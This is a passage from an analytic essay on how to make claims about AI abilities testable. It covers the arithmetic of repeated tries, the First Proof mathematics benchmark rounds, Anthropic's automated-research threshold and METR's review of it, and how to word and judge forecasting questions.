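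Critics also asked why the models couldn't write a program to solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student wanting to use software in a calculus exam, which is a fair answer if the claim is about unaided reasoning. They then cite the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without comprehension. But Searle's argument applies just as much to a system that succeeds without tools, so anyone who relies on it can't also treat unaided puzzles as a test of comprehension.

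Newer models show the same division on a different task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on problems built from circuits, at depths of up to 255. Both still collapsed on deep problems without tools, but were much steadier when they could run code. "Language models lose their way in long exact calculations done without tools" was a good prediction in 2025 and remained one in 2026, but it doesn't justify expecting a model to fail at the same calculations when it can run code.

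### Right definitions and wrong uses

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands a concept by asking a few well-chosen questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and the questions catch most of them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls these keystone questions and argues that models can answer them correctly without understanding the concept. A model might explain that the first line rhymes with the third in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then write a verse in which it doesn't. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built, and describes it as pervasive.

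People who can define a concept can usually use it, so a claim that a model lacks real understanding can be tested by comparing how often the model and people misapply concepts they have defined correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model defines 95 of 100 concepts correctly and misapplies 19 of those (20%), while a group of people defines 70 correctly and misapplies 7 of those (10%). A correct definition would then be weaker evidence of being able to use the concept when it came from the model than when it came from a person. Before the test, a sceptic could predict that the model's rate will be at least twice the human rate and publish the list of concepts, or a fingerprint of the file containing it.

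The human rate matters because people also misapply concepts they can define correctly. Physics students can often recite Newton's third law and still say that a lorry hits a car harder than the car hits the lorry. If the human rate is well above zero, such a mistake doesn't prove that a model or a student understands nothing.

If models often misuse concepts they can define, that would most weaken the case of enthusiasts who argue from exam results, because passing an exam on definitions would not show that a model can use the concepts. The solution is to test directly whether models use the concepts correctly. A model that used them as reliably as people do would refute the prediction, regardless of how well it defined them.

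### A worked example: "it remembers, it does not reason"

Suppose a sceptic says that a model which gets 90% on a public set of mathematics problems is relying on memory rather than real understanding. Reasoning should help a system solve new versions of a problem it can already solve, whereas memory alone should not. The sceptic picks 200 of the problems, writes an altered version of each, and predicts that the model will score at least 10 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. A group of people takes both sets to check that the altered problems are no harder.

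The model gets 90% of the originals and 80% of the altered problems. If the two samples are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The interval therefore runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. A real fall is very likely, since zero is outside the interval, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 15. The sceptic has met the threshold without showing that the true fall is 10 points or more.

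The next table shows how often the model would meet the threshold over many repeats of the whole test, assuming its true score on the originals is 90%.

| True fall | Chance of a measured fall of 10 points or more |
|---|---|
| 0 points | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | about 6% |
| 10 points | about 50% |
| 15 points | about 91% |

A threshold of 10 points is a good way to tell no fall from a large one, but when the true fall is 10, the measured fall is about equally likely to land above or below the threshold. The two sides can still use it as a simple rule for settling a bet, provided they both know this. To be confident that the true fall is at least 10, they would need to require the whole interval to lie above 10, which would take a measured fall of about 18 points. They could also use more problems, with about 1,070 in each set needed to cut the margin of error to 3 points.

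Matching the problems also helps. Each altered problem is paired with an original, so the samples are not independent, and the sceptic can count the pairs in which the model got only one right. Suppose it solved only the original in 26 pairs and only the altered version in 6. The fall is still 20 problems out of 200, but the interval narrows to about 5 to 15 points.

The human group needs to be larger than people might expect. Suppose the people score 85% on the originals and 80% on the altered problems, with 200 independent answers to each set. The model's score fell by 5 points more than theirs, with a margin of about 10 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Fourteen people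 solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Other people, asked to pick out the one new problem among five, were right 21.83% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The new problems clearly weren't much harder, though fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Even a precise fall of 10 points would not show that the model doesn't reason, because it still solved 80% of problems it could not have memorised in that form. Suppose it has memorised a share m of the originals and always gets those right, and that it solves any other problem, old or new, at a rate r. Then

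fall = m × (1 − r)

If r is 80%, a fall of 10 points means that m is 50%. The model would have memorised half of the originals and also be able to work out four problems in five. If r were 95%, the fall could not exceed 5 points even if the model had memorised every original. The fall depends on reasoning as well as memory, so a small fall doesn't show that a model has memorised little.

The claim "It remembers, it does not reason" needs a prediction about the altered problems themselves. The sceptic might predict that the model will solve at least 85% of the originals and at most 40% of the altered versions, while people's scores on the two sets will differ by less than 5 points. A score of 80% on the altered problems would refute this. A sceptic who finds 40% too low to risk probably believes something milder, such as "memory inflates its score", and the original threshold suits that claim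 well. An enthusiast who says the model does reason should also name a figure and accept that a lower score counts against the claim.

### When every prediction has failed

Suppose the sceptic has made predictions like this for three tasks and the model has passed them all. If the sceptic thought that a model without real understanding had a 70% chance of failing each task, and a model with it a 20% chance, then each pass is 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 times as likely without understanding as with it. If the tasks are different enough to count as separate evidence, three passes lower an 80% probability that understanding is missing (odds of 4 to 1) to about 17% (odds of 0.2 to 1). A sceptic who is still at 80% can't have thought that the tasks had much to do with understanding.

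The tasks may have been the wrong ones, and the sceptic is free to propose another. But once earlier predictions have failed, listeners should want a more specific one, and perhaps better odds. The sceptic may also say that real understanding is an inner mechanism, which only a study of the network's internals could test.

If the sceptic has no further task and no mechanism in mind, only an essence qualifier remains, and even three hundred passes wouldn't refute it. But the sceptic can no longer say "it doesn't really understand fractions, so don't let it mark the homework", because that advice relied on predictions that failed. Freiesleben thinks that results which fit the network partly justify using words such as "reasoning" for a model, even if nothing inside it matches what the word refers to in people. That partial justification is enough when deciding whether to let the model mark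 homework.

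## How to fix what counts as being able to do something

Claims that AI "can" or "cannot" do something usually leave out the test conditions, so people assume different ones. For example, a prediction that a model will solve at most 40% of a set of problems doesn't specify whether the model gets one try at each problem or ten, or whether it may run code.

| Condition | What the claim should say |
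|---|---|
| Tries | How many attempts the system gets, and who picks the best one |
| Budget | The most it may spend on a task, including failed attempts |
| Tools | Whether it may search the web, run code or use a proof checker |
| Human help | What a person may tell it after it has started |
| Elicitation | How much work people may put into prompts, software or further training beforehand |
| One system or several | Whether a single system must do every task |
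| Release | Whether a company's unreleased models count |
| Reliability | Whether one success is enough, or what share of tries must succeed |

Changing one condition can reverse whether a model counts as able to do a task, and the more generous condition can cost less. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could keep its reasoning than when it kept only its notes. According to ARC Prize, the better run cost $19,000 and the worse one $26,000.

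### What it means for a model to be able

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted an old idea about human abilities in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). On their account, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

The word "would" makes this a claim about suitable conditions, which tests so far may not have provided. A pianist is still able to play a sonata when there is no piano in the room. Similarly, a model may have an ability that nobody has yet given it a proper chance to use.

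"Tried" is harder to apply to a machine. A model that refuses a request or misreads an unclear one hasn't tried in the relevant sense, so its failure is poor evidence that it can't do the task. For example, someone who had run Jones and Bergen's Turing test without giving GPT-4.5 a persona would have concluded that it couldn't pass. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos drew the same lesson, "One prompt isn't enough," from attempting a set of mathematics problems in February 2026 (*Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*).

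But elicitation also needs a limit. Almost anyone could speak Finnish after five years of lessons, which doesn't mean they can speak it now. Similarly, a claim that allows unlimited further training is about what a model could become. A sceptic who means today's model should say so, and should also say how long people may work on prompts and on the software around the model.

"Reliably" excludes lucky successes. A beginner who hits the bullseye once in a hundred throws can't hit it reliably, and a model that proves a theorem once in a thousand tries can't prove it reliably either. But in mathematics one correct proof is enough, however many failed attempts came before it. If the model is connected to a program that checks every proof and discards the wrong ones, the two together will prove the theorem quite reliably, as long as someone pays for a few thousand tries. So the answer to "Can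 AI prove it?" may be no for the model and yes for the larger system.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
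| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Scott Alexander's bet on image models required one good picture in ten on at least three of five prompts. A model that gets each picture right only one time in ten has a 65% chance on each prompt. Its chance of passing at least three prompts is then

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. If the rule had allowed one picture per prompt, the same model would have passed less than 1% of the time. Neither rule is wrong, but only the stricter one fits a claim that a model draws what people ask for.

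Requiring every try to succeed has the opposite effect. A system that is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An enthusiast can therefore say that the system succeeds "nearly always", while a sceptic says it succeeds "about a third" of the time on the same task.

The formula fails when the tries aren't independent. A model that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half would have an average success rate of 50%. Ten tries at each problem would leave it at 50%, but the formula gives 99.9%. Anyone who wants to know how much extra tries help has to measure it.

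Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. Lean can do this for a formal proof. If the proofs are written in prose, a person must read all ten and pick out the good one, and that person may be supplying much of the skill.

### "We tested it and it cannot"

Now suppose a team runs a model 100 times and it fails every time. The team can rule out a high success rate but not a low one. To find the largest p that fits the result reasonably well, set the chance of 100 failures to 5%:

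(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

A model that succeeds on 3% of tries has about a one in twenty chance of failing 100 times in a row. If that happens, it still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 tries. Testers could therefore report that a model cannot do a task and see the same model do it the next day.

As a rule of thumb, if a system fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The team in the example can properly report that the success rate was probably below 3% with this prompt, these tools and this budget. That is enough for an employer choosing a system to work unsupervised, but not for someone worried about a dangerous ability, because an attacker may be able to try thousands of times.

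The same arithmetic applies to a set of different problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026, with $300 to spend on each problem and no human help. A solution counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. If the 68 problems represent a larger group of similar ones, a system that solved none could still have a true success rate of about 4%. Astra's two solutions are therefore weak evidence that it is better than the others.

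Reports of success need to include the total number of attempts too. OpenAI's October release covered 372 mathematical problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000. That is a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only the problems that OpenAI described as fully solved. "AI solves hundreds of open problems" and "AI fails on nine open problems out of ten" were both true of these results. The rate can't be compared directly with Astra's 3%, because the problems and budgets differed.

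### Meeting the objection that it had seen the answer

Sceptics are often right to suspect contamination, but someone who raises it after every success without saying what evidence would rule it out has made the claim unfalsifiable.

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that nobody can refute enthusiasts' claims that a language model discovered something new, because outsiders can't search its training data, which may already contain the discovery in another language or in different words. Reports also tend to leave out failed attempts and the conversation between the scientist and the model. Mossel would require companies to publish the training method, the data with a search tool, the model and the full transcript.

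Asking for transcripts is reasonable and would have been useful in most disputes about human help. The demand for data is much harder to meet, so under Mossel's rules hardly any claim about a leading model, including a sceptic's, could be tested. It is easier to choose problems whose answers nobody has published.

Open problems meet that condition, but if a model fails to solve one, nobody knows how hard the problem was. A problem that someone has solved but not published is a better test of a claim about what AI cannot do, because a person has shown that it can be solved.

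### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started a test of this kind, called First Proof. They posted ten lemmas (minor theorems used in proving larger ones) from their own unpublished work, along with encrypted proofs. Anyone could work on the problems for about a week before the organisers released the key. They wanted to know how AI systems did "on their own, without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026).

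Even so, some material had leaked. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that a proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of the first proof. In the organisers' own trials, public models solved the ninth problem but not the first. The available sketch was evidently not enough for them to solve it, so evidence of contamination makes a success less convincing without proving that memory explains it.

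The organisers hadn't arranged formal grading, and people counted the results differently. A month later, Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) credited OpenAI with five correct proofs and Google DeepMind with six, one of them disputed. Between them, the companies had solved as many as eight problems, at least partly. People using public models had solved three. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, put the combined total at "at least six".

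The companies may have used better unreleased models or better software, or people may have helped the models. OpenAI disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and that mathematicians gave feedback. For some problems, it posted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and it admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls the suggestions "strictly against the rules". Google said that nobody had intervened in its model's work, but outsiders could not check this.

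Having a person choose the best of several attempts can raise the success rate a lot. If a model has a 30% chance of proving a lemma on each try, three tries raise that to 66%, provided the person can spot the correct proof. Measuring how much a suggested strategy helps is much harder. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much the humans and the AI each contributed once people were involved.

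The organisers responded by running the systems themselves. For the second round they accepted only public models, or publicly released software that calls them, and turned down offers to test companies' internal models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no further contact. The organisers then gave the answers random animal names and sent each to two or three expert referees, who didn't know which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

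| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Unreleased models | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Grading | Online discussion | Blind referees | Blind referees, with negative scores for errors |
| Best system | 6, one disputed | 7 | 9 |
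| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

The June figure for the best system is First Proof's later count for ProofCouncil, a program built by academics that calls several companies' models. The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), counts six out of the nine problems it analyses. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because its connection to OpenAI kept timing out. It was fair to count this as a failure for the entry, but it isn't evidence about what the models could do, because on Harding and Sharadin's account they never got to try.

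The slight drop in the totals between February and June is better explained by stricter rules, longer proofs and the loss of the internal models than by AI getting worse. Comparing June with October is safer, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The second round is also a good example of "we tested it and it cannot". In April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten. They couldn't test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because it wasn't available on terms that kept the problems private. Five weeks later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the ten by First Proof's count, at a total cost of $117.

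Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems missing from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. Though the problems themselves were missing, the training data sometimes contained the ideas needed to solve them. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and some reused his labels for points and lines without citing him. On another problem, about random processes, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

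The referees could tell these cases apart partly because each contributor had written down beforehand what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it seemed. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Writing this down beforehand turned a complaint about copying into a prediction, and the sceptical part of that prediction was correct for his problem.

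The October round shows how much a model's results depend on budget and software. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. But elaborate software can also make a model do worse. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra as one of two models behind MerLean, an entry that solved only four. Someone who had tested Astra only through MerLean would have badly underestimated it.

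Negative scores added another complication. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank, for which it scored zero, and got three of the other five right. That is 30% of the problems, or 60% of the answers it gave. The first figure is more useful to someone who needs a particular theorem proved, and the second to someone who has to read the proofs.

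### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

AI companies make limit claims in official safety documents, where the conditions matter to more people than the two sides of a bet. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people inside the company used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR instead based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. A lack of reports from a large number of users is better evidence than one missing survey answer, though it is weaker evidence about uses that a company keeps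 private.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research before its next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new version as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
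- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not just faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

"Observes or expects" joins two different claims. Measurements can show that progress hasn't yet doubled, but a company's expectations depend on forecasts that outsiders rarely see. Including expectations makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waited to observe the doubling might react too late. It also means that a company can't show it is below the threshold just by saying that progress hasn't doubled yet.

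The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

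METR therefore found that the public report had understated the acceleration, even though its wording may have been literally true. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

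The same day, METR published its own estimate after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

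The estimates by Lorica and by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, show that the figure depends on what goes into it.

| What the estimate includes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |
| The range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models as well as Anthropic's | 1.4 |
| An earlier estimate, before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
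| The same estimate with those models added | about 1.9 |

People also drop conditions when they repeat a result. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, leaving out "on well-defined tasks". METR's evidence is much less informative about messy work with no clear right answer, and Anthropic's threshold is about overall progress.

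Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers have to rely largely on its judgment of evidence they cannot see.

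Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

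So Anthropic met the threshold on the "expect" part of its wording. Anyone who cites the filing as an admission that AI has already doubled the speed of research is claiming more than the company did, although METR's central estimate supports that claim for well-defined tasks. To make the observed half of the threshold just as clear, Anthropic would have to name the measure of progress, the baseline dates and the models that count, and say whether the central estimate or the whole range must reach two. By METR's figures, the observed half was met in November under the first rule but not the second.

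## How to write the question, choose judges and plan for disputes

Anthropic can clarify its own threshold, but a sceptic and an enthusiast need a text that both accept and that a stranger could apply years later. Few people write one, and vague wording lets both sides avoid finding out who was right. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described pundits who have "mastered the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a vivid scenario but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can score their predictions.

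Even people who choose their words together can mean different things by them. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, once had to explain to an official what "a serious possibility" of an invasion meant. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, Kent meant about 65%, and the official had assumed much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had chosen the phrase with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives "might happen" an even wider range, from 10% to 90%.

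They also describe two defences that forecasters use after a miss: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. An enthusiast whose date for AGI has passed can use either. A sceptic can use the first in reverse, by saying that AI only just managed a task.

### The claim and the criteria

The first step is to write one sentence that both sides accept as a statement of their disagreement, but people tend to skip this step. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* was a response to a post that put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at over 30%. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by a set date. The seven included high scores on several benchmarks and a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes.

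A reader objected that the bet didn't contradict the post. At the odds offered for 2030, taking the bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the seven would happen, and the post had said 30%. One of the two bettors replied that all seven were much easier than AGI and so much more likely. Another reader thought that an AI might take over every country and still be unable to wash dishes. They were arguing about the purpose of the bet, which is much easier to discuss before anyone has named a stake.

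The second step is to write criteria that pass Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question fails the test if someone who knew every future fact would still have to ask what you meant. Metaculus gives an example of a question that fails: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could see everything AI systems will ever do and still not know how to tell one goal from another.

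*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) contains a few dozen predictions with probabilities, and the wording of the predictions ranges from very good to hopeless.

| Prediction | Wording | What a clairvoyant would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI referees chess from video | Misses fewer than 1% of blatant touch-move violations | Which violations are blatant? |
| AI rewrites a big program in another language | The new version passes all the project's existing tests | Nothing, for this part |
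| AI stops making up facts (first route) | People have "widely acknowledged" that it almost never does | Which people, and how many? |
| AI stops making up facts (second route) | It does so about a hundredth as often as GPT-4 on a good benchmark | Which benchmark? |
| AI writes a film script | "More or less comparable to a big-budget studio film" | Comparable in what, and who says so? |

The chess question is the best of these. Under the touch-move rule, a player who touches a piece has to move it. Ren and Khoja give people time to look for videos that fool the system. They compare the system with a careful person who knows the rules, so it doesn't have to be perfect. In cases that people find ambiguous, the system must give a reasonable justification more than 90% of the time.

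The pass mark should be where the two sides are most unsure. *Best practices for question writing* compares asking when AI could do 100% of jobs with asking when it could do 99.999%. The answers could be many years apart because of a few odd jobs such as "underwater basket weaving". A similar problem arose in mathematics, where Ren and Khoja gave AI an 85% chance of writing an *Annals*-quality paper in number theory by the end of 2029, but only a 40% chance of outperforming most mathematicians in *all* areas by the end of 2028. The extra year explains some of the gap, but the answer to the second question is also no if AI does badly in even one niche area.

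The headline needs the same care, since many people read nothing else. Metaculus has its moderators check that it is no broader or narrower than the criteria.

### Sources and judges

The third step is to name a resolution source and a substitute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* includes the example of a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as no. In such cases, Metaculus assumes by default that people want the true answer, unless the question's author has stressed that the question is about the source's own behaviour. Its *Question template* also has a line for a secondary source.

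Metaculus also advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede. A person under pressure not to say those words will use vaguer ones. The same problem applies to a question that depends on a company declaring that it has built AGI.

Mathematics has unusually good sources. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) lists several, including a database of Erdős problems, the First Proof project and a registry of formalised proofs called Palomar. They are much more useful for checking whether someone has proved a theorem than whether anyone has understood it.

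The fourth step is to choose the judge at the start. Two people bet in 2016 on whether restaurants would "regularly" sell meat grown from cultured cells. Near the end of 2021, according to Rethink Priorities, nobody could tell how to settle it, because the bet's terms didn't define "regularly" or even "restaurant". They ended up with an arbiter who had to define these words as well as apply them, when anyone could already see which definition would favour which side.

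A judge should have nothing to gain from either answer. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule for disputes about the dishwashing robot was to email the first author of the paper or video and ask whether the robot met the conditions. That person knows the robot best but also wants it to pass. It would be better to ask the author for the error rate and let someone else decide.

A single judge is quicker and more consistent than a panel, but a panel makes fewer mistakes, though it costs more. If each judge would get a borderline case wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. The gain disappears if the wording is misleading, because all the judges are then likely to make the same mistake. A simple way to fill a panel of three is to have each side name one judge and let those two choose the third. The text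 should also name a reserve, since a judge may fall ill or take a job at an AI company.

### Borderline cases, changes and dates

The fifth step is to decide borderline cases before they happen. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, would cost a human life. The question was presumably meant to cover military clashes, but a fatal accident in which a warship ran over a fishing boat would also have counted. Similarly, a question about whether a government would nationalise an AI laboratory could resolve as yes if the United States took over Ford to save its car factories, because Ford had a research division for self-driving cars.

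Each side can spend an hour listing ways to win on a technicality. The two sides then rule on each one. For AI, the list will nearly always include a case where a person gave the system a hint and a case where someone had already published the result in another form.

The question also needs rules for early settlement, voiding and amendments. It can settle as yes before the deadline, but that answer shouldn't be final immediately. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Leech and colleagues counted three proofs that the company had withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of the subject. A wait of 90 days would catch most such errors. If nobody runs the required test, the question should be voided rather than settled as no.

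Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens, and usually notes any changes in the question's text. Two people with a private bet can change any of its terms if they both agree in writing and neither yet knows the result that the change would affect.

The last step is to set a deadline, which should be a calendar date with a time zone, because "in the next ten years" becomes unclear once people forget when the question opened. A start date is also useful because it prevents arguments about whether something has already happened. A second deadline two years after the first takes little extra work and shows whether an enthusiast whose prediction had not come true by the first was wrong or just early.

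### Two tests of general intelligence

Matthew Barnett later wrote a Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test and defined all three adjectives. *Long* means at least two hours in a row. *Informed* means the judges and the human contestants are all experts on AI and the ways it fails. *Adversarial* means the judges try to expose the machine and the human contestants try to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants.

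The pass mark is clever because a machine indistinguishable from a person would rarely miss it. There are five human contestants, and half the judges must rank the machine above at least one of them. Each judge would put an indistinguishable machine last of the six one time in six, so with four judges it would fail less than 2% of the time. The same machine would have missed the Loebner silver medal three times in ten.

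But Barnett set no minimum number of judges. Suppose a poor machine has a 20% chance of beating one of the five in any judge's ranking. It passes a one-judge trial 20% of the time, but a ten-judge trial only 3% of the time. Since the question resolves on the first credible report of a pass, developers could keep running small trials until one succeeded. The administrators may reject a test that wasn't "well-designed", so the definition still relies on their judgment.

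In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that is closer to what most people mean by AGI. A machine or a skilled professional would get a computer with a web browser and video calls. A judge then sets several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Nobody reveals the task beforehand, so companies can't tune their models to it.

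Ng's letter was only a proposal, and it doesn't pass the clairvoyance test. It doesn't specify a date or the number of judges or tasks. If a machine did well in the call centre and badly at bookkeeping, people could disagree about whether it had passed.

Barnett's pass mark can fix this. The test would use 20 computer-based jobs chosen at random, with three professionals hired in each. The machine passes a job if an employer who sees only the work ranks it above at least one of the three, and it passes the test if it passes at least 12 jobs by the end of 2028. Typical professionals would beat the weakest of three others in 15 of the 20 jobs on average, and would pass the test about 96% of the time. A machine that could pass 40% of such jobs would pass the test only about 6% of the time.

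### Precise questions about the wrong thing

Many people object that a question precise enough to settle is no longer the question they cared about. Metaculus, for instance, calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers to ask for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The second question is much clearer, but the score could fall sharply without the country collapsing.

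Tetlock accepts that there is a tension between rigour and relevance. He said critics compare forecasting tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Barnett came to a similar view of his bet with Besiroglu. Looking back, he thought it had been "really bad" even for someone who expected slow progress. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in the bet, and he no longer thought a score of 80% showed much competence.

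There are three main ways to handle the problem.

| Design | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strict criteria | A stranger can check the answer | It can turn on a technicality or measure the wrong thing |
| Broad discretion | The judge can follow the intention | Forecasters have to predict the judge as well as AI |
| Several narrow questions | Each is easy to settle, and together they cover more | The parts may not add up to the whole |

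*Systematizing Epistemics*, an online discussion, describes the choice between the first two as a choice about when to decide the details. People can write them in advance, or they can state general principles and a procedure for deciding the details as they come up. Waiting makes sense when nobody can foresee what AI will look like at the deadline. It also requires a judge whom either side would still trust after losing, so it works better for a bet between two friends than for a market with thousands of traders.

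Tetlock prefers to ask several narrow questions that people can settle, such as whether China's navy will clash with Japan's around the disputed islands and how much China's defence budget will grow. Nobody can settle the broad question "Will China become more aggressive?" Margaret Levi, a political scientist in his audience, objected that such events might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, saying that they only shift the balance of a debate. He also suggested having forecasters predict what a panel of experts will say about the broad question on a later date.

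Anyone who bundles questions together should be careful with the pass mark. If seven unrelated events each have a 20% chance of happening, there is a 42% chance that at least two will happen. A bet that no more than one will happen is therefore much riskier than it sounds. Reporting each answer separately is usually better.

The best way to settle most claims about AI's limits is probably to write two or three questions with strict rules, and to have experts make the important judgment in at least one of them without knowing whose work they are judging. The rules prevent most disputes about procedure, and the experts can still judge the quality that people care about.

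### A worked example: mathematics "in the human way"

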